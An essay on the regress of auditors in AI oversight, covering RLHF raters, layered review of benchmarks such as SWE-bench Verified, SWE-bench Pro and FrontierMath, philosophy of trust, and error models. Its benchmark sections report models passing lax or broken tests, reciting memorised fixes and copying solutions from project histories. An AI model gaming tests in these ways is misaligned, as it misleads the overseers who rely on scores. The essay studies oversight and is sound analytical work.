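# The regress of auditors in human oversight of AI

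## Why every checker seems to need a checker

People judge what AI systems produce, and developers use those judgments to train the systems and to decide whether to release them. The judges make mistakes and can cheat, so other people review their work. The reviewers can err and cheat too, so they also seem to need reviewers, and this regress of auditors has no obvious place to stop. The problem is much older than computing. Ancient philosophers asked how anyone could justify a belief if every reason needs a further reason behind it, and people have long asked who should check guards, judges and officials.

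### How human judgments get into a model

Most of the judgments come from raters, people who assess AI outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model. The model writes several answers to the same question and a rater picks the best one. *PLLuM* (2025), an account of a family of Polish language models, describes how annotators ranked four answers to a prompt from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. Each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons. Annotators could skip ambiguous cases, but the project capped skips at 40% for ranking and 5% for a separate scoring task.

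No staff could read every answer that a model writes during training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers human raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher ones. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly, with the reward model judging them in place of the raters. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives cost as the reason for handing oversight to cheaper AI judges of this kind, and concedes that they will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

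Before release, evaluators test the finished model and decide whether it is acceptable. This also depends on human judgment, even when they use a benchmark, because someone wrote the answer key. Answer keys can be wrong often. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) scored language models against labels from human annotators, then re-read 46 records on which a model and the annotators had disagreed. The annotators were wrong in 10 of the 35 errors attributed to OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of the 31 attributed to GPT-4o. Because the study re-read only disagreements, it did not measure how often a model and the annotators had agreed on a wrong label.

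### A wrong answer and its reviewer

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. One draft answer warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and refers the patient to a pharmacist. The other is warmer and better organised, and says that ordinary doses are fine for a few days if taken with food. A rater comparing the two does not know about the interaction and picks the second. One such mistake among many thousands of comparisons hardly matters. But if other raters have the same gap in their knowledge, they will make the same choice, the reward model will learn to score confident reassurance highly, and the chatbot will produce more of it.

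The example is invented, but doctors can fail in a related way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Expertise helps, but experts have to read an AI's answer to judge it, and reading it can sway their judgment.

So the developer adds a reviewer, say a pharmacist, to re-examine the rater's choices. This is an audit, and it adds a layer of reviewers above the raters. Real projects work this way. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for programs that judge whether a computer-using AI agent has done its task, had six graduate students as annotators. Three of them independently labelled each recorded run and wrote down their reasons, and disagreements went to three experienced researchers, the meta-reviewers. The work took roughly 800 human hours, including re-verification of a hard subset.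 This arrangement works well when one of the three annotators knows better than the others, but if all three have the same blind spot, they will agree and the run won't go to the meta-reviewers.

The pharmacist may be out of date, tired, or paid by the case and in a hurry. If the rater needs checking because people make mistakes and can cheat, so does she. She will probably make fewer mistakes than the rater on questions about drugs, which is a gain, but somebody still has to judge whether she does.

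In practice, fully checking a judgment can take as much work as making it, so reviewers tend to take part of the lower layer's work on faith. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed AI judges' verdicts on the work of AI agents, but only for runs in which the judges had flagged at least one error. Reviewing the other runs would have meant doing the original, more cumbersome evaluation themselves, so no one reviewed the runs whose errors every judge had missed.

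### The argument in premises

The worry can take the form of a short argument:

1. One may rely on a judgment only if someone has checked it.
2. A check is itself a judgment.
3. There are only finitely many checkers.

If no one may rely on an unchecked judgment, someone must check the rater's verdict. That check is also a judgment, so it needs a check too, and so on. With only *N* people available, a chain of *N* + 1 judgments must use somebody twice. This is harmless when her verdicts concern unrelated matters, but when the question is whether she is sound, meaning competent and honest enough for her task, her soundness would rest partly on her own word. The chain must therefore either circle back on itself or end at a judgment that nobody has checked. In the second case, no one may rely on the unchecked judgment or on any that depend on it. If circles do not count as checks, no one may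 rely on any judgment at all.

At least one of the claims that produce the regress must be false, and it is unlikely to be the claim that the supply of checkers is finite. The claim that a check is a judgment looks weaker, but even an automated check depends on one. A program that runs code against a set of tests may not judge anything itself, but somebody decided that those tests cover what matters. People make that judgment once, in advance, instead of in every case, which saves a great deal of labour but still leaves a judgment to check.

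This leaves the rule about relying only on checked judgments, which seems sensible when applied to one layer at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for instance, accepts that training on users' preferences can be part of an oversight system, but only if someone audits the approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality. The problem arises when the rule covers every layer, including the auditors' own.

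Two preprints from 2026 treat the regress formally. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes each agent by a partition, a sorting of all possible inputs into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The rater in the warfarin case cannot distinguish the safe answer from the dangerous one on medical grounds, so both fall into the same group. Only someone with a finer sorting can certify that hers is fine enough, and that person's sorting then needs certifying too. If the number of inputs is finite, a chain of ever sharper evaluators reaches the finest possible sorting after finitely many steps, but there is no way to establish that a given evaluator has reached it. The rater can expose a reviewer who confuses cases that she can separate. She may also notice that the reviewer separates two cases that look identical to her, but she cannot tell whether the reviewer's answers on them are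 right, and those are the cases for which she needed a reviewer.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below. Its theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether the supervisor at any given level will keep working correctly, and that adding another level on top leaves the same problem. Even if the proof is right, this standard is extremely demanding, and few overseers of any kind have ever met it. No hospital, for example, has an algorithmic guarantee that its pharmacists will always be correct. A supervisor could fail the standard and still be right 99 times in 100, and there could be good evidence that it is. The theorem would rule out certainty but leave open how much reliance is reasonable.

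### Three ways for a chain to end

The pattern comes from ancient scepticism. Sextus Empiricus, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) places probably in the second or third century CE, set out five "modes" for getting an opponent to suspend judgment in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. In the three most important modes, the sceptic asks for the reason behind a claim, then for the reason behind that reason. The opponent can keep giving reasons forever without reaching a starting point, give a reason that itself depends on the disputed claim, or stop at something he assumes without proof. Sextus thought all three options hopeless. Philosophers now call them Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic they associate with the modes.

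An endless chain of checkers is impossible because there aren't enough people. Checking becomes circular when two groups vouch for each other, or when people need a model's help to check that same model. It is disputed whether alignment schemes that end in trusted humans have this flaw. Organisations nearly always end the chain at a trusted top layer, whose judgments everyone relies on without a further check. *OSReward* stops at three meta-reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) allows human oversight to contain further layers of human oversight, and places all of it within a larger system that runs through management and regulators and ends at government.

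Sextus had two objections to stopping the regress at an assumption. Anyone may assume the opposite with equal right, and if assuming is allowed, one might as well assume the conclusion and skip the proof. The second objection applies fairly well to AI. If a developer may trust the pharmacist unchecked, why not trust the rater unchecked and save the pharmacist's salary? The answer has to be that some assumptions are less risky than others. Assuming that three pharmacists are right about two hundred cases, with reference books open and no quota to meet, is much less risky than assuming that several thousand hurried raters are right about everything. This answer gives up on proof and settles for reducing the risk. It would not have satisfied Sextus, but his own remedy, suspending judgment, is of little use to a developer, because suspending judgment about releasing a model means, in practice,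 holding it back.

Most modern theories of knowledge begin by denying some step of the trilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on skepticism explains. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs get their support from something other than beliefs, usually experience. The closest equivalent in oversight is checking the outcome, such as whether a patient on warfarin bled. Coherentists accept mutual support among beliefs, and face the objection that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can be disconnected from reality, much as two auditors can agree on every case and be wrong every time. Infinitists think an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief, though nobody has proposed an endless chain of auditors. Other philosophers say that chains of reasons end in posits that have no justification.

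The most useful idea here for oversight is an externalist one, which the encyclopedia traces to Alvin Goldman. On this view, an experience can justify a belief because it is reliably connected to the truth, whether or not the believer can establish the connection. Likewise, a layer of reviewers can be sound even if no one has shown that it is. If the pharmacist is right about ibuprofen, the chatbot learns the right answer even if no one has checked the pharmacist. The regress threatens only the knowledge that a layer is sound, but a developer who has to choose a top layer would still like to have that knowledge.

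### Trust and what it is placed in

For the regress, trust means reliance without a further check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers define it as reliance plus some extra factor, such as the other person's goodwill, which would explain why people feel betrayed by a friend but only let down by an alarm clock. The simpler definition is enough for oversight, and it is consistent with many accounts in which trusting makes the truster vulnerable. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party.

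Checking on someone conflicts with trusting them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way. By the end, the trust seems to be gone. But the follower is relying on his own eyes, and anyone he reports to is relying on him. A check moves trust from the person checked to the checker. In a Reith lecture reproduced by the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued more generally that elaborate measures against betrayal must ultimately rest on trust, and that the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

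Trusting the pharmacist means trusting her competence, her honesty, and her values or instructions. She has to know that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination. She could know this and still approve the answer to get through her pile, or to spare the rater trouble. Or her employer's guidelines may require her to reward brief, reassuring answers, and she may pass the dangerous answer by applying them skilfully and in good faith. In that case she is sound in the sense above, because she does her assigned task well, and the fault lies in the task. These failures need different remedies. Testing her on cases with known answers will expose a lack of knowledge, but it may miss dishonesty if she can guess which cases are tests. It won't reveal bad guidelines if whoever prepared the known answers followed the same ones.

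The classical versions of the problem are nearly all about honesty. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked "who will guard the guards themselves?" about men set to watch over wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took the line to mean that guards are no solution because nobody can trust them either, though he thought the chain of guardians could end well under some conditions, even among self-interested people. Some five centuries before Juvenal, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. His remark comes in a passage about drunkenness and may not be Plato's whole view. Lane (2023), in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*, argues that Plato took the abuse of power far more seriously than readers have generally recognised. Neither Juvenal nor Glaucon had to worry much about a loyal, sober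 guard who could not recognise a thief. With AI that worry comes first, because the systems under review increasingly produce work that their reviewers could not have produced themselves.

If some trust must remain, the amount can still be reduced. Trust can rest on three people or three thousand, and it can cover every judgment or a small sample. The trusted people may need to be brilliant, or they may only need to recognise a right answer when shown the evidence. Each reduction takes experts' time or adds delay, and *OSReward* used 800 hours on a single benchmark. Evidence is needed on how little trust is enough for a given risk, and on how much work and delay it takes to reach that level.

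## How layers of review are built, and what audits of the experts found

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has a well-documented review hierarchy. Developers used the set for about eighteen months to compare how well their models write code. The problems came from SWE-bench, a larger collection from 2023. Each one starts from an issue, such as a bug report, filed about a real open-source Python program. Programmers on the project had already resolved the issue and written tests to confirm the fix. A model gets the issue and the old code, and must change the code to pass the tests, which the model cannot see.

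Those programmers are the bottom layer, though they didn't know their tests would be used to evaluate AI. They wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and such tests can reject other fixes that work. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The programmers added a warning that the setting did nothing, and their test passes only if the warning's wording matches exactly. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so a model that sensibly makes the setting work will almost certainly fail.

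OpenAI added a second layer of review by having 93 Python developers examine 1,699 problems. Three developers separately examined each one, judging whether the description gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They rated each issue from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant that the problem was unfit for use. They could also describe any other serious fault in their own words.

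OpenAI settled disagreements automatically by using the most severe of the three labels, so any one developer could veto a problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the problems, including some good ones, as OpenAI acknowledged. About 540 remained, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from those, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

The top layer was OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI wrote the rubric that defined the labels, and its engineers labelled 50 problems, taking care to be confident of each label. Developers who wanted to join had to pass tests that used those 50 problems, and got detailed feedback on their answers. The later work of the 93 developers therefore depended on the rubric and the engineers' labels.

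### Accuracy means agreement with the layer above

The entry tests counted a developer's labels as accurate when they matched the engineers' labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers had misjudged five of the 50 problems. A developer who judged all 50 correctly would have scored 90%, while one who gave the same answers as the engineers, including the five mistakes, would have scored 100%. In any hierarchy that scores people against their reviewers, accuracy means agreement with the layer above. Agreement is still worth measuring because carelessness tends to lower it, but people who want a high score do best to predict what the reviewer will think, even when the reviewer is wrong.

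A model taking a benchmark is in the same position as the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation found that its grading program was faulty on one of the hardest problems. Five configurations of OpenAI's models had answered it correctly, so Epoch AI adjusted their scores, although the models' mathematical ability had not changed.

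The standard at the top can also change while people are applying it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar (2024) studied the use of language models to grade the output of other language models. The graders inherit the faults of the models they grade, so a person has to check them. Shankar's tool, EvalGen, asks that person to grade a sample of outputs, then selects the automated graders that agree with her best. This makes her the trusted top layer, and it works best if her standard is fixed. In practice, people needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so people could not have written those criteria down in advance.

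Someone grading a chatbot's replies to patients might start out wanting them to be correct and brief. After thirty replies, she realises the chatbot should also ask which other drugs the patient takes. Her first thirty grades follow a standard she no longer holds, so an automated grader that matches them perfectly will miss what she now cares about most. She could regrade them, but her standard may change again as she grades the next thirty.

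OpenAI's standard for coding problems shifted in a similar way. In February 2026 it called tests "wide tests" if they checked for features the description had left out. By July it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the description instead of the tests. In 2024 it had no separate rating for tests that were too easy to pass, so developers could report them only in the free-text field. The July 2026 audit gave such tests their own category, and engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark under review. So when a later audit finds faults in material that experts approved, the first reviewers may have seen some of them but considered them minor or had no category for them.

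### Coding problems that three developers had passed

Epoch AI underestimated how many problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. Before anyone re-examined the benchmark, Epoch was confident that the share was only 5% to 10%, because the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix and three people with a detailed rubric had then vetted every problem. The inference was reasonable given these layers of review.

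In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models were reaching a limit or the remaining problems were faulty, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked whatever they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

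The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, so they were much more likely than the rest to be faulty. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a program that does the job with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one of these, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description mentions only one.

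All 82 had got past three developers, any one of whom could have removed them. Some probably received a label of 1, for a minor flaw, but requiring an unguessable name hardly seems minor. More likely, such flaws are difficult to notice by reading, because the description, the official fix and the tests all fit together. The flaw shows up when somebody tries to solve the problem in another way, and models had by then tried thousands of times.

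GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software, which it had apparently seen during training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Engineers could not have found this fault by inspecting the problems, however many OpenAI hired, because it lay in the models' training data.

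### A replacement with more layers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built partly to avoid these faults. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro* how they made it. Software engineers set up a working environment for each program. An automated process ran the official solution against the tests several times and dropped problems with inconsistent results. People then checked every test and removed any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. They also wrote a list of requirements for each problem and, where the tests expected particular function names, gave those names to the model. Providing the names should have prevented failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

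In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The audit covered the 731 public tasks out of 1,865. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This group found 200 broken tasks. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249. The engineers had to form their own view before seeing the automated analysis, which was sensible because an AI's wrong answer easily sways experts.

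OpenAI's 30% therefore lies between the two groups' counts, 27.4% and 34.1%, and no ground truth was available to show which was closer. Both groups worked only on tasks the filter had flagged, so neither count includes any broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. The unflagged runs in *Counsel* left a similar gap.

The scores themselves are a sign that the benchmark is flawed. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The top model must therefore be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those have tests so lax that incomplete work passes. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or found the solution somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding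 test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

People outside the hierarchy had also warned about the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended it. One participant in the discussion there described auditing the whole set alone and finding 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The participant had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. One person's unpublished audit is weak evidence, and the range is wide, but the findings overlap with the kinds of fault that OpenAI later confirmed. The complaint had no effect because nobody was obliged to answer it.

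OpenAI has an interest in these results, because a developer benefits when a test its model failed turns out to be faulty. But the audits also found problems that inflate scores, such as lax tests and memorised answers. The specific examples are easy to confirm, since anyone who can read Python can see that a test loads a function whose name isn't in the description.

### Mathematics problems that experts had reviewed twice

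FrontierMath should have been easier to get right, since every problem has a definite answer and more than 60 mathematicians helped create it. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Errors were no more common in Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, than in the other tiers. In Tier 4, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of 300 in Tiers 1 to 3.

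The second reviews covered a random sample, which avoided the kind of bias that complicates the 59.4% figure. But a random sample gives an unbiased estimate only of how often a second reviewer will object. If the second reviewer overlooks the same errors as the first, the estimate of the error rate will be too low, however large the sample is. Taking the two figures at face value, the second reviewers caught about one faulty problem in eight. The real proportion may differ, because Epoch AI added problems after the 2024 reviews and may have counted as errors some things that those reviewers would have let pass. Even so, small differences in definition probably don't explain so large a gap.

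Checking this sort of problem is slow, since a typical one takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem from scratch can easily repeat the author's mistakes. Even a published problem could contain an error for a long time before anyone reported it. A reader, writing in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* on LessWrong, found that the first sample problem Epoch AI had published contained a formula that made no sense. Apparently no one had told the authors. The mathematician who wrote the problem joined the discussion and confirmed the mistake.

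The low estimate of FrontierMath's error rate also affected an estimate of how many problems were beyond AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved by at least one model, and guessed that repeated attempts would not raise this above 70%. The original estimate of the error rate was 7%, but the paper allowed for 10% to be conservative, which left 20% of the problems probably beyond the models of the day. The 2026 audit found errors in about 43% of the problems in those tiers, nearly enough to account for every problem that no model had solved. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones needn't be the same, because a model can match the official answer to a faulty problem. But the 20% estimate relied on an error rate about a quarter of the one the audit found.

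Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected problems but the rankings stayed similar. So a buyer choosing between two models would have lost little by trusting the old version. The errors would have mattered more to someone using the scores to decide whether a model had become dangerously capable. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified for this kind of decision, because it tracks coding ability as part of its policy on severe risks and feared that faulty problems would make its models look less capable than they were.

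### How the errors came to light

In these three cases, the scale of the problem first emerged from evidence outside the original hierarchy of reviewers, not from another round of experts reading the same material. The starting point was a set of problems that a model kept failing for SWE-bench Verified, a filter that read models' attempts for SWE-bench Pro, and an AI-assisted review for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A thorough human review followed before the corrected version came out. People still had the final say each time, but they used the outside evidence to decide where to look or what to look for.

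Improvements in the models help to explain why so many errors surfaced in 2026. As a model improves, faulty problems account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems have a wrong official answer, and that a model never matches a wrong answer by accident. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 525 in all, and fewer than one in ten of those failures is due to a faulty problem. A model that solves 98% of the sound problems fails only 69, of which 50 are faulty. In late 2024 no model could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath, so a failure was almost no evidence that the problem was faulty.

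*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project from spring 2026, in which 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, most of them at a three-day workshop. Contributors first had to submit a question and its answer, and only later a full solution. They found several of their own mistakes while writing out the solutions. All the contributors could then see one another's questions, and their discussions led to more corrections, some of them major.

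A review by a language model then flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The organisers raised them with the authors, who reworded 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the project dropped three more. Later rounds of testing led the authors to correct another four answers. In three cases they adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. In the fourth, both the author's and the model's answers were wrong, so even a wrong objection can be useful if it leads a competent person to recheck her work.

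The Leipzig rules also show how selecting difficult questions for a benchmark tends to select questions with errors. A question qualified only if at most three of five models got it right. This rule excluded easy questions but easily admitted those with wrong official answers, because a model that solved one correctly was marked wrong. To compensate, Stump and colleagues sent the questions that no model had solved back to their authors for another look.

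Evidence from models misses errors that a model shares with the official answer, because the model is marked correct and nobody has a reason to check. This is a bigger problem for the warfarin question, where the model may share its raters' misconceptions, than for a mathematics problem with a long numerical answer, which two solvers are unlikely to get wrong in the same way.

### Inspecting financial auditors

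Benchmark makers re-examined their experts when scores looked odd or someone grew curious, but financial auditing in the United States has a permanent system of review. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years, even if their results look fine.

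The inspectors examine parts of selected audits, many of which they choose because they seem risky. The share of inspected audits with deficiencies is therefore a poor guide to all audits, much as the 138 hard coding problems were a poor guide to the full 500. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, but the company's accounts may still be correct.

The Act also lets a firm that disputes an inspection report ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to review it. The Commission appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its rules and budget, and in turn answers to Congress and the courts.

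## What another layer of review adds

Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the audits they read. Suppose a share *e* of the auditors' judgments are wrong. If reviewers examine a random share *s* of the judgments, and catch and correct a share *d* of the errors in that sample, the share still wrong afterwards is *e*(1 − *sd*).

Suppose raters make 10,000 judgments about drug questions and get 1,000 of them wrong. A pharmacist re-examines a random 2,000, which will contain about 200 of the errors. She catches and corrects 80% of those, or 160, so 840 remain and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.4%. A more careful pharmacist would change little, because 800 of the errors are in judgments she never sees. To correct many more, the developer has to pay for more reviewing or find a way to send her the doubtful cases.

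She will also overturn some correct judgments. If she overturns a share *f* of the correct judgments she examines, she adds (1 − *e*)*sf* to the error rate. With *f* at 2%, she overturns 36 of the 1,800 correct judgments in her sample, and the final error rate is 8.76%.

The harm from overturning correct judgments is small when the raters are poor, but it matters more as they improve. Suppose the raters get only 200 of the 10,000 wrong, and the pharmacist reviews everything. She corrects 160 errors but spoils 196 correct judgments, leaving 236 wrong, which is more than the original 200. At these rates, her review helps only if the raters are wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. Asking her for a written reason whenever she overturns a judgment would probably lower *f*, though it might also discourage her from correcting real errors. How much *f* matters depends on the task. OpenAI accepted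 a high *f* when it let any one of three developers veto a coding problem, because losing a good problem did less harm than keeping a bad one.

### The last reviewer's errors

Suppose pharmacists review, one after another, all 10,000 judgments from the raters who are wrong 10% of the time, and each catches errors and spoils correct judgments at the same rates. The error rate falls to 3.8% after the first review, 2.7% after the second and 2.5% after the third. It never falls below 2.4%, because at that level each new pharmacist would spoil as many judgments as she repaired.

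The last reviewer to decide a case limits how accurate the result can be. If she gives the wrong verdict on 5% of cases regardless of earlier verdicts, the final error rate is 5%, even if the layers below were perfect. A reviewer who pays attention to earlier verdicts can do better than she would alone, but the final error rate is still at least the smaller of the rate at which she misses errors and the rate at which she creates them. This floor applies only to the cases she decides. In a sampled review, cases outside the sample keep the errors of the layer below.

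The mathematician John von Neumann found the same limit in machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956). Computers then used vacuum tubes that often failed. He assumed that each part gives the wrong output with some fixed probability, ε. The machine's output is the output of its last part, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that part.

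Voting reduces errors up to a point. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and a voting part passes on the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If the voting part also fails with probability ε, the total error is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With copies that are wrong 20% of the time and a voting part that fails 5% of the time, the error falls to 14.4%. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again lowers the error to 10.0%. Further repetitions lower it to 7.5% and eventually to about 5.9%, slightly above the failure rate of a single voting part. If voting parts fail one time in six or more, repeated voting moves the error toward 50%, which is no better than chance.

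The method also needs many parts. In the version that von Neumann could prove to work, each part must fail less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of parts roughly triples with each further step in the machine's longest chain of operations. A chain of ten steps needs about 59,000 parts, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

He then removed the floor by designing the machine so that no single part determines its output. Each message travels on a bundle of many lines, and it counts as a yes if a large enough share of them are on. The machine then fails only if many parts fail together, and with reliable enough parts and large enough bundles, the designer can make the chance of that as small as they like. The closest human equivalent is a large panel that decides by vote. Counting the votes is so easy that the counter adds almost no error.

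Both methods depend on errors being independent. Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, though he acknowledged that letting failures depend on one another would be much more realistic. He also had to shuffle the lines in each bundle between stages, because lines that branch from the same source carry the same mistake, so their votes aren't independent. A review team can also shuffle its assignments so that three reviewers don't all start from one colleague's notes, but this won't help if they all learned the same outdated advice about ibuprofen.

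When reviewers share a gap in knowledge, each extra layer of review quickly becomes less useful. For example, 1,000 errors might consist of 500 slips, which any reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 500 common misconceptions, which any reviewer catches 10% of the time. The first reviewer catches half of the errors, but 450 of the 500 left are misconceptions. The second reviewer therefore catches only 90, rather than the 250 that the first reviewer's rate would suggest, and the third catches 45 of the remaining 410. A developer who had tested these reviewers on fresh work would find that each catches half of all errors, and would badly overestimate what the second and third add. FrontierMath's second reviewers may also have been left mostly with errors that reviewers tend to miss.

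### Doubt about the top layer

So far the reviewers' rates have been fixed, but in a real organisation they may depend on who is watching. A pharmacist under a competent and honest supervisor will probably do better work than one whose supervisor approves everything, and the supervisor's work may depend on somebody further up. If nobody is sure about the top layer, it might seem that nobody can be confident in the layers below it either.

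In 1929 the American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis made an argument of this form about reasons, claiming that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. If each reason is only probable and rests on another that is only probable, he argued, we have to multiply their probabilities, and an endless chain of fractions multiplies to zero. Hans Reichenbach disputed this with him for more than twenty years. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, side with Reichenbach. Lewis's multiplication leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis still doubted that including this chance would save an endless chain from zero, and challenged Reichenbach to prove it. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply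 the proof.

Their mathematics carries over to layers of reviewers. Let a layer be sound with probability *a* if its overseer is sound, and with probability *b* if its overseer is not. If the overseer is sound with probability *P*, the layer is sound with probability

*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*P*.

The same formula then gives the probability for each lower layer in turn. A change in *P* at the top is multiplied by (*a* − *b*) at each layer below, so the change three layers down is (*a* − *b*)³ times the original.

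Two hypothetical organisations each have three layers below the top. In the first, people do fairly good work even under a bad overseer, so *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.6. In the second, they do excellent work under a sound overseer but almost always fail without one, so *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.1. The table gives the probability that each layer is sound, first when the top layer is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and then when it is certainly sound.

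| Layer | *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.6, doubtful top | *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.6, sound top | *a* = 0.99, *b* = 0.1, doubtful top | *a* = 0.99, *b* = 0.1, sound top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| First below | 0.775 | 0.950 | 0.545 | 0.990 |
| Second below | 0.871 | 0.933 | 0.585 | 0.981 |
| Third below | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.621 | 0.973 |

Removing all doubt about the top raises the bottom layer only from 0.905 to 0.926 in an organisation where people work well unsupervised, but from 0.62 to 0.97 in one where they depend on supervision. The second organisation, with *a* at 0.99 and *b* at 0.1, would need 27 layers to reduce the top's influence as much as three layers do in the first. A developer who wants to depend less on the people at the top would therefore do better to hire and train reviewers who are careful when nobody competent is watching than to add layers.

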